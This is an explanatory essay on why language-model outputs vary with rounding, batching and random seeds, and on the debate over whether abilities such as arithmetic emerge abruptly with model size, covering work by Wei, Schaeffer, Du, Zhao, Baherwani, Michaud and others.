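The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. An ordinary computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order varies mainly because a server processes requests in batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it affects how the computer splits up its sums. *The Unseen Variable*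 recounts that the lab requested the same text 1,000 times at temperature zero from a large open model and got 80 different versions. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 were identical.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rounding difference can change a text. On one hardware set-up, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two texts were identical up to that word, but after it the model was continuing a different sentence. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model with 7 billion parameters, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged with a common 16-bit number format, which keeps between two and three significant digits.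 With a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven, 2.2% diverged.

Changing the number format alone can change the text a model produces. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Across six models and three tests, the two formats produced different texts for between 49% and 100% of prompts.

Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for repeatable output. This removes only the rounding differences. The model is still as sensitive to small changes as before, so a slightly different prompt can still lead to different text.

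In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied how a model's output changes when the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network are slightly altered. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters at temperature zero. In about 90% of cases, the original and altered runs at first produced the same tokens, and the internal difference between them sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs quickly diverged.

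They also limited how many earlier tokens could influence the next one. With an intermediate limit, the two runs never separated, because they produced enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of range. When the limit was large enough to keep the prompt in range, the runs eventually separated.

Jaca and colleagues regard this as a signature of chaos, but a Lyapunov exponent describes smooth exponential growth rather than a sudden jump, and they could not obtain a reliable overall exponent. Farid wrote in November 2026 that nobody had measured one for ordinary text generation. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports positive exponents, but in a modified process that feeds a blend of the possible next tokens back into the model. Even a tiny change in the probabilities then affects the next input, whereas in ordinary generation a change too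 small to alter the choice of token leaves the text the same.

Farid found that two small, older models, run at temperature zero, eventually kept repeating the same passage for 37 of 40 prompts, which is the opposite of what chaos would predict. One early difference in a long generation can change everything after it, as in chaos, but this doesn't happen in every model or for every prompt.

### A single forward pass

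The comparison is much looser for a single forward pass. A Lyapunov exponent describes growth over an unlimited number of steps, but a language model has a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 according to Farid. One can still calculate the average growth rate over those layers, called a finite-time exponent, though an error cannot keep growing after the last layer.

Farid calculated such exponents for two small models from the Pythia family, with 6 and 12 layers. In both, the disturbance that grew most became roughly a thousand times larger between the first layer and the last, partly because the network's numbers got larger in general. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore grow to only about 10⁻⁷ by the end of the pass. Training made individual layers much more sensitive, but it raised the sensitivity of the whole stack far less, because consecutive layers no longer amplified the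 same kinds of disturbance.

In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, a disturbance grew in the early layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. A 2025 paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, uses "quasi-Lyapunov" exponents to argue that a model's reasoning resembles a chaotic system, but describes its evidence as preliminary.

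### Is sensitivity a sign of emergence?

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are emergent. As part of his case, he cites Summers and Dinneen's result and compares it with Lorenz's rounded numbers. He concludes that neural networks are highly sensitive to subtle changes, "which allows them to acquire system-level capabilities".

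Summers and Dinneen's networks all learned to classify images about equally well, which counts against the idea that sensitivity gives a network its abilities. If it did, we might expect a tiny change to affect whether a network acquires them. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with random weights, which can't yet do anything useful, were orders of magnitude less stable than networks already trained on another task.

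Havlík has a better argument about nonlinearity. In a purely linear network, any number of layers is equivalent to a single layer, so the network can't learn complicated patterns. Summers and Dinneen's linear networks were also the ones that showed no sensitivity. Nonlinearity is therefore needed for both learning complicated patterns and sensitivity, but that doesn't make sensitivity the cause of the abilities or evidence for them. The logistic map, for example, is nonlinear and extremely sensitive but doesn't learn. Abilities that appear with one random seed but not another, as in some controlled experiments, would be more relevant to Havlík's claim.

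### Single answers, single runs and averages

Sensitivity makes it hard to predict the exact wording of a long answer, or which questions a newly trained model will get wrong. It matters less for an average over enough cases. On a test of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 hardware set-ups. Each problem was worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers had a large effect on accuracy. On the test of 500 problems, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, even though over 90% of the answers had diverged somewhere in their wording.

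For the same reason, a small improvement in a single run is weak evidence that a new method works. If accuracy varies by 0.2 points between runs that differ in one digit of one weight, a method that scores 0.2 points higher may have done so by chance. Summers and Dinneen note that the usual remedy, training several copies, is expensive.

Averaging over repeated runs works only while the set-up stays the same. If we replace the 4 in the logistic map with 3.82, x still wanders irregularly, but with 3.83 it settles into a cycle of three values. Someone who had recorded a million steps at 3.82 would know very accurately how often x falls in each range, but would have no reason to expect the cycle at 3.83. Similarly, if we train a hundred models of the same size, we can get a good estimate of how well models of that size perform, but we can't tell from them what a model ten times larger will be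 able to do.

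## What is seen when models of different sizes are compared

Researchers study how abilities depend on size by giving the same tests to small and large models. Much of the debate about the results began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such comparisons from earlier work. They call an ability emergent if only the larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat at the level of guessing and then turns upwards, so extending the flat part would not have predicted the improvement.

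"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" mainly compares five families of models: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples before the question. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking LaMDA to write out a chain of thought improved its answers to mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters.

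Performance that stays flat as models grow may still improve at a larger size. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one example. Its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training task might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

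The standard example is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci that Krakauer and colleagues cite.

The score appears to leap in the last step, but that step multiplies the size of the model by 13, with no model in between, while the first step only roughly doubles it. The score rises eightfold in the first step and tenfold in the second. Even the 1% score is better than chance, because always guessing the most likely total would be right about once in a thousand problems. It is also unclear which size to call the threshold. Wei and colleagues put it at 13 billion parameters, but a model of that size is right only 8% of the time, which is too rarely to be useful for arithmetic.

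### How a measure can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability p that a token is right | Whole ten-token answer right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
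|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

As p, the chance of getting each token right, rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer falls from five to one at the same steady rate. But the share of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply to 35%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly to someone who counts only perfect answers.

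Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size with a scaling law. If the loss per token for a model with N parameters is (c/N)ᵃ, where c and a are positive constants, then p = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ), which rises smoothly with N. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent and use the formula only as an approximation.

The same reasoning largely explains the addition scores. If we treat every answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% mean that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Digit accuracy then rises slightly more per doubling in model size in the first step than in the second.

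A multiple-choice test can produce a jump in scores even when the answer is a single token, because the usual score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. With two options, a model's score on a question stays at zero as the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 49%, then changes to full marks at 51%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy seemed to jump for the longer answers. When they instead counted the tokens that had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. They also set more problems, because a model that gets 0.1% of questions right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions but should get about ten right on a test of 10,000. On the larger tests, even the smallest model did better than chance.

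Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claims of emergence from BIG-Bench, which, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, is a collection of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. More than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or the usual multiple-choice score. This percentage would be more informative if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those measures overall, since a very common measure would account for many of the claims anyway. More direct evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps in multiple-choice scores disappeared when the researchers switched to a measure based on the probabilities the model gave to the options.

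The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained image classifiers whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, then counted a success only if a network classified every image in a set correctly. When the sets contained several images, an "emergent" ability appeared.

Chance may explain some of the other cases. By one count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures and 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. A few of these would probably appear to show a jump in performance even if there were none.

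Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models are mirages, but not that the models cannot have any. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying there was no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The experiments don't support a statement that broad, because a property can change smoothly and still belong only to the whole. The temperature of a gas, for example, changes smoothly, but no single molecule has a temperature.

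### Whole answers and remaining jumps

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that partial success is little use to people who need an exact answer, a point the minimum-circuit essay also made. He agreed that a smooth measure would be valuable if it let researchers predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He and his colleagues had found in their 2022 paper that, among small models, the probability given to correct answers rose steadily with size on six tasks while scores stayed near chance. This did not tell them at what size the scores would rise.

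Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as she nears one metre. Her coach could predict roughly when she will succeed, because the coach can measure her jumps and knows the hurdle's height.

For many tasks, nobody knows how capable a model must be to succeed. Long reasoning may require a model to get many steps right in a row, and we may not know what the steps are until someone has solved the problem. Windows on Theory points out that we might then predict a model's loss exactly without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot.

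We can therefore use the p¹⁰ argument to make a specific prediction only if we know what a complete answer requires and can extrapolate p to larger models. We know what addition requires, and researchers have since tried to extrapolate p with forecasting methods. For a mathematical proof that nobody has found, we can't set the exponent because we don't know how many steps the proof needs.

Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. In Wei's example, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, several measures that give partial credit still rise sharply at the same size, and the loss on the correct answers has a large kink. On some other tasks, performance gets worse over several sizes before it suddenly improves, and he doubts that a different measure would make this look predictable. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic similarly told Quanta Magazine that the literature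 contains jumps even for one-step predictions and continuous measures.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on 12 sets of questions and plotted its scores against its loss at the time.

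On every test, the three models scored about the same when they had the same loss, despite their different sizes. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation.

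The team also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on no more than 500 billion tokens each. All of them stayed close to chance on those four tests. A model with 6 billion parameters could therefore have the ability or lack it, depending on how long it was trained, so size alone cannot determine whether a model has the ability.

This result partly answers the objection about measures. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability the models assigned to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. With four options, a model that assigns 100% to one option at random will average 1.5, while one that assigns 25% to each will score 0.75,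 and neither score requires any knowledge of the questions. Before the threshold, Du and colleagues' models scored no better than 0.75.

The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly just because a model is becoming less overconfident. The Brier score was also the measure that removed LaMDA's jumps, so it matters whether LaMDA's scores were already better than it would have got by giving every option equal probability.

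A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size if the amount of training text is fixed. The usual scaling law is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)ᵃ,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and a are constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7, and each tenfold increase in size halves the part that is still removable. A model with 10 billion parameters will then have a loss of 2.2 and be about to improve on MMLU, while one with 100 billion will have a loss of 1.95 and be well past the threshold.

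*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained to recall and continue sequences. The larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in models of every size, and another at slightly over 0.1. In another comparison, however, the smallest model acquired an ability at a higher loss than the rest.

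Loss thresholds thus allow specific predictions across sizes, but only after someone has found the threshold. Du and colleagues found the threshold of 2.2 by training models past it, and their method can't give the threshold for an ability that no model yet has. They warn that larger models may not bring any new thresholds. The number also depends on their training text and their way of splitting text into tokens, because losses from different sets of text are not directly comparable. Scores began to climb gradually when the loss reached 2.2, which fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence but not the popular picture of a model suddenly becoming able to do mathematics.

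### Learning from the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues offered another explanation in 2024, in a passage that Havlík quotes. They argued that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from solved examples or instructions in its input, without changing its parameters. They also argued that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helps models use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples.

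If they are right, many surprising abilities are uses of a single one, learning from examples in the prompt. A model that has become good at this may start to succeed at unscrambling words and at answering questions in Persian without having acquired two separate skills. Krakauer and colleagues describe the growth of this ability with size as predictable. But even if we could predict exactly how good a model will be at learning from a prompt, we would still need to know how good it has to be for each task.

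Havlík objects that the explanation treats some inputs as special. He argues that nothing distinguishes an example from an instruction or the question at the level of individual neurons. All are patterns of activity, and the network as a whole produces the answer. This description of the network seems right, but it doesn't refute the explanation. Even if we can't tell examples from questions inside the network, we can remove the examples from a prompt and see whether the ability disappears.

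### Crystals, trained networks and two senses of emergence

None of these graphs would satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, who want evidence from inside the network. They list five conditions and would use the word "emergence" only where at least some of them hold.

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation, which allows a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly as some variable passes a critical value, and its new organisation allows a new description.
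3. Compression: the system uses compressed representations internally and gains accuracy or efficiency from them.
4. Novel bases: the system develops a set of building blocks for encoding regularities, much as an alphabet encodes words.
5. Generalisation: what the system acquires from one task helps it with different ones.

Their contrast between crystals and trained systems is part of a broader one between "knowledge-out" and "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, such as a crystal, complicated structure comes out of simple parts following simple rules. A knowledge-in system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, takes in a lot of structured information from its surroundings.

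A language model's scale combines its number of parameters with the amount of text it was trained on, which weakens the comparison between jumps in test scores and phase transitions. A physicist studying how water freezes can vary the temperature and hold everything else fixed. A larger collection of text, however, may contain more worked arithmetic problems or more Persian, so increasing a model's scale can also change what it has had a chance to learn.

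A jump in a score also doesn't show that anything has reorganised inside the network. In the ten-token example, an increase in p from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the share of perfect answers, and this could happen because the network got slightly better at what it was already doing. Krakauer and colleagues do find one result from inside a network persuasive. In unpublished work on an image network, Guth and Ménard found that the statistics of its learned features changed from an exponential pattern to a power law at the size where its error peaked before falling again.

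Havlík also rejects Wei and colleagues' definition, but he concludes that trained networks are emergent in the same sense as physical systems. An artificial neuron only computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. The ability to recognise a cat is spread over the whole network, and no single neuron has it. Havlík borrows Bedau's idea of a property that one can derive only by simulation, and suggests that training is the simulation for a network.

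He thinks size is not what causes these abilities. If engineers had only ever built large models, they would never have seen small ones fail, but the large ones would still have their abilities, and those abilities would still have causes. Water freezes because it gets colder, even though the number of molecules stays the same. Du and colleagues' results support him, since continued training took their models past the threshold with no change in size.

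Havlík's claim is plausible if he means weak emergence. Nobody knows how to work out from a neuron's arithmetic and the training text whether the trained network will be able to add. But the claim then covers every ability of a network, including those that improve smoothly, and it gives no reason to expect one ability before another. His comparison with physics requires more than weak emergence, because physicists can describe a gas with a few variables that obey their own laws. He suggests scaling laws as a possible counterpart to the gas laws. Loss behaves somewhat like such a variable, since it follows from model size and training data, and it predicted test scores in Du and colleagues' experiments. Their work is therefore better evidence for his analogy than he allows when he says that the debate about loss thresholds misses what emergence really is.

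Krakauer and colleagues would want more than this, because loss measures how well a network performs but doesn't explain how it adds. Whether they are right not to call the ability emergent depends on what researchers find inside large models. If these models turn out to add by a compact procedure that also works on new problems, they will meet several of Krakauer and colleagues' conditions for emergence.

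Their contrast between crystals and trained systems is hard to apply. They doubt that an ability is emergent if training has in effect programmed it. A language model is trained only to predict text, but text contains sums, arguments, recipes and computer programs, so one could say that training programs in almost any ability. They partly accept this, writing that claims of emergence get weaker the more information about the world language contains. To decide a particular case, we would need to know how much of the ability was already in the training text, and developers rarely publish that text.

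### Few sizes, few runs and changing recipes

Whichever definition of emergence is used, the comparisons leave wide gaps between model sizes. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If the two smaller models fail a test and the largest passes, the improvement could have begun anywhere between 62 and 540 billion, and it could have been steep or gradual. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap between the two largest, where the scores rise most. Wei accepts that a graph with enough sizes might be smooth, but thinks the long flat stretch would still be notable because nobody could predict the later rise from it.

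Researchers also usually do only one training run at each size, because large models are expensive to train. If a model with 60 billion parameters fails at a task and one with 500 billion succeeds, every training run at the larger size may produce a model that succeeds, or this one may have done so by chance. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help to distinguish these cases.

Comparisons between families are even less reliable, because developers change the training text and methods along with the size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training text with more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from splitting numbers into separate digits. They note that nobody has tested each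 difference separately, because of the cost. Du and colleagues mention that a 13-billion-parameter model from a later family, LLaMA, beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU.

Thresholds can also fall after researchers have found them. One early study found that training on instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar results at 11 billion with a different type of network. Wei and colleagues therefore say the size at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability. A threshold from their list reflects what one group's models could do with the training methods and prompts of the time. It does not establish the smallest size at which a model could ever have the ability, and a failure at the largest size does not show that the next model will fail too.

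## What controlled training experiments show about how abilities appear

To separate the effect of a model's size from luck in training, experimenters train the same network many times at each size, using the same data and changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Size decides the outcome if every run fails at one size and every run succeeds at a larger one, but it only affects the odds if some runs succeed and others fail at the same size, for example if three in ten succeed.

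Suppose 20% of runs learn a task at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large size. The chance of success rises steadily with size, but someone who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success. The switch is as likely to come between small and medium as between medium and large, so chance determines where the threshold appears.

Experiments with many random seeds are practical only for small models. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one set of experiments on models with 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens, which made it impractical to repeat every experiment.

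### Runs that split into successes and failures

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that did not.

As the networks got bigger, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. On a similar task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that gave a smooth curve and another that gave an abrupt one.

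There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs at addition suddenly began to appear. But success became the most common outcome only in larger networks. The minimum-circuit argument concerns the size at which a network can learn a task at all, whereas a graph with one run per size is more likely to show the size at which most runs learn it. If these two sizes are far apart, some models that seem too small for a task could have learned it with a different random seed.

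Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which can change smoothly, and still found two groups. All-or-nothing scoring therefore does not fully explain the split.

Training large language models from scratch dozens of times was too expensive, so researchers took an existing model with 0.5 billion parameters and reset the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer to random numbers. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam, repeating the process with 80 random seeds. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some runs scored close to zero and others scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, and the low-scoring models did worse than that because they did not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the format of the exam, and less how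 much it knew about history or law. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, given the same mixture, consistently scored around the level of guessing or above.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question starts with "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, but a simpler rule would move "doesn't" because it comes first. All the question examples in training fitted both rules. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences that separate the rules. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The larger models were more systematic, but the random seed still affected which rule they learned.

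On the counting task, widening the network reduced the share of successful runs over part of the range of widths, although the successful runs kept improving. Average performance across all runs therefore fell and then rose again.

Many abilities depend much less on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds in each of 3,264 combinations of a grammatical pattern and a training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a learning score derived from accuracy, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.160. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, whether a change in training helped each category of task was the same for all three seeds at 3 billion parameters, but its effect on an overall grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes repeated training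 runs of Pythia language models as broadly stable, with a few outliers.

Three seeds can easily miss a split, though. If one run in ten fails, all three will succeed 73% of the time.

### When an ability appears during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied whether and when an ability appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run has 154 saved versions, called checkpoints, most 1,000 training steps apart.

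In one task, Baherwani and colleagues gave models a string followed by the same string without its last token, and tested whether they could supply the missing token. They counted the ability as present once a model gave the correct token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models learned the task at widely varying points in training, while others of the same size had not learned it by the end, after 143,000 steps. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. Failure may still be possible at those sizes, because ten runs would all succeed 35% of the time even if each had a 10% chance of failing.

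Three more tasks gave similar results, but the abilities appeared at different times. Early in training, even small models learned to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The ability to continue a numbered list also appeared abruptly, and sooner in larger models. The hardest task was to work out from a sentence about John and Mary that John was giving something to Mary. In most runs, even models about the size of GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters, often lacked this ability. So knowing that a model had acquired one of these abilities would not have been enough to predict when it would acquire another.

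The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, also rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. This counts against the explanation that the scoring created the jumps. We can't tell exactly how sudden the change was, because a rise over several hundred steps could fall entirely between two consecutive checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the networks. A transformer has components called attention heads, which control how much information the calculation at one token takes from each earlier token. Before the string-copying ability appeared, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

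The researchers tested whether these patterns contributed to the new ability or were only a by-product of it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later checkpoint. They repeated this for each head, picked the 16 with the largest effect, and replaced all of those patterns together. This recovered most of the improvement in the correct token's probability. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already produce much of the improvement once these heads attended to the right tokens.

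This is strong evidence about the tested prompts, but each "ability" was a single prompt. Other examples of the copying task became solvable at different steps. When Baherwani and colleagues compared pairs of examples in the 410-million-parameter models, the two lists of 16 heads shared about six on average, which is well above chance but fewer than half. What appears suddenly may therefore be narrower than a general ability to copy.

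These experiments are better evidence for Havlík's view than the networks that Summers and Dinneen trained, which all reached similar accuracy, because here the random choices in training affect whether a network acquires an ability. But the larger Pythia models all learned to copy despite different seeds, so the ability can't come from sensitivity to the seed.

### Two tasks with a known attention pattern

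Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks that each have one. In one task, the network sees 16 random binary digits and has to predict 16 more. Each new digit is the parity of three of the original digits, meaning it is 0 if an even number of the three are 1 and 1 if an odd number are. The same three positions always determine a given new digit, but the network has to learn which three from examples.

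Parity is unusual in that knowing some of the inputs is no better than knowing none. If the three digits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0, but someone who knows only two of them still has a 50% chance of being right. The loss therefore stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output digit. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random seed.

When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention heads towards the correct digits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Calculating parity was easy once the network had the right inputs, and the long wait came from having to find them.

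The search became harder as the input grew. With 8 input digits, the networks could learn the task no matter how many digits each answer depended on. With 16, they struggled most when it depended on about half of them. With 32, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps except when the answer depended on one digit or on all of them. The number of possible combinations of digits probably explains part of this. There are 70 ways to choose four digits from 8, but 12,870 ways to choose eight from 16 and about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32.

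The other task used cellular automata with four colours. The network saw successive rows of cells generated by one of 256 rules, and had to infer the rule and predict the following cells. Each cell depended on only three cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As Baherwani and colleagues lengthened the rows to 256 cells, the networks spent longer making no progress and then improved more abruptly. With 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps.

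Pushing attention towards the right three cells again shortened the initial wait, to about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules or colours had little effect on the wait, except when it made the task too hard to learn. Learning the same kind of automaton could therefore be smooth or abrupt, depending mainly on how many cells the network had to search.

Making the network bigger helped only if the extra parts suited the task. More attention heads improved performance on both tasks. Extra layers helped with automata that followed many rules, but not with the parity task, which a one-layer network solved reliably and networks with 8 or 12 layers did not solve within 10,000 steps. MLP-Mixer, a different type of network, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automata. The number of parameters alone would not have been enough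 to predict these results.

### How many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Abrupt learning seems hard to square with scaling laws, in which loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is a sum of many small jumps. In their model, predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given one or not, and it learns them in order of how often they are useful. The skill in position k on the list is useful for a share of predictions proportional to

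1 / k^(α+1),

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose α is 1 and each prediction needs exactly one skill. The shares must then add up to 1, so the kth most common skill has a share of 0.608/k². The most common skill accounts for about 61% of predictions, the next for 15% and the next for 7%. Suppose also that every skill takes up a million parameters, and that the loss on a prediction is 1 if the network lacks the skill it needs and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the total share of the skills the network has not learned.

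| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Reduction in loss from one more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.392 | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.0579 | 9% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

From 10 million parameters up, each tenfold increase in size divides the loss by almost ten, so the points lie close to a power law. In general, the removable loss in this model falls in proportion to 1/n^α, where n is the number of skills learned. The 101st skill lowers the average loss by only 1%, which would be hard to see on a graph, but it lowers the loss from 1 to 0 on the predictions that need it.

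Real curves are much flatter. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for six Pythia models, which means a tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by only about 17%.

If we know the list, we can also use the model to predict the size at which each skill will appear. In the example, a skill that is useful once in 10,000 predictions is 78th on the list, so it should appear at about 78 million parameters. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting real abilities this way, by estimating how often each would help predict the training text.

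They tested the model on a data set of 500 parity problems, each depending on three of 100 digits, with some problems much more common than others. Average loss followed a power law, while networks learned individual problems abruptly, roughly from most to least common. Results were less regular when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data. They suggest that a network's starting weights may influence which problems it learns, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' findings.

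If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills take more training data. In the example with α equal to 1, a network given ten times as much data would learn only about 3.2 times as many skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training. It also considers the Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so loss falls faster. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes real networks either.

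### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". The original experiments included addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 97 if the total is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trained on half of the possible pairs and was tested on the other half, as *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes. It soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs rose only much later.

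Grokking differs from the jumps in the Pythia models and the parity task, where the training loss had not yet fallen. A network that groks has already reached a very low training loss by memorising the answers, so the loss gives little sign that anything else is about to happen.

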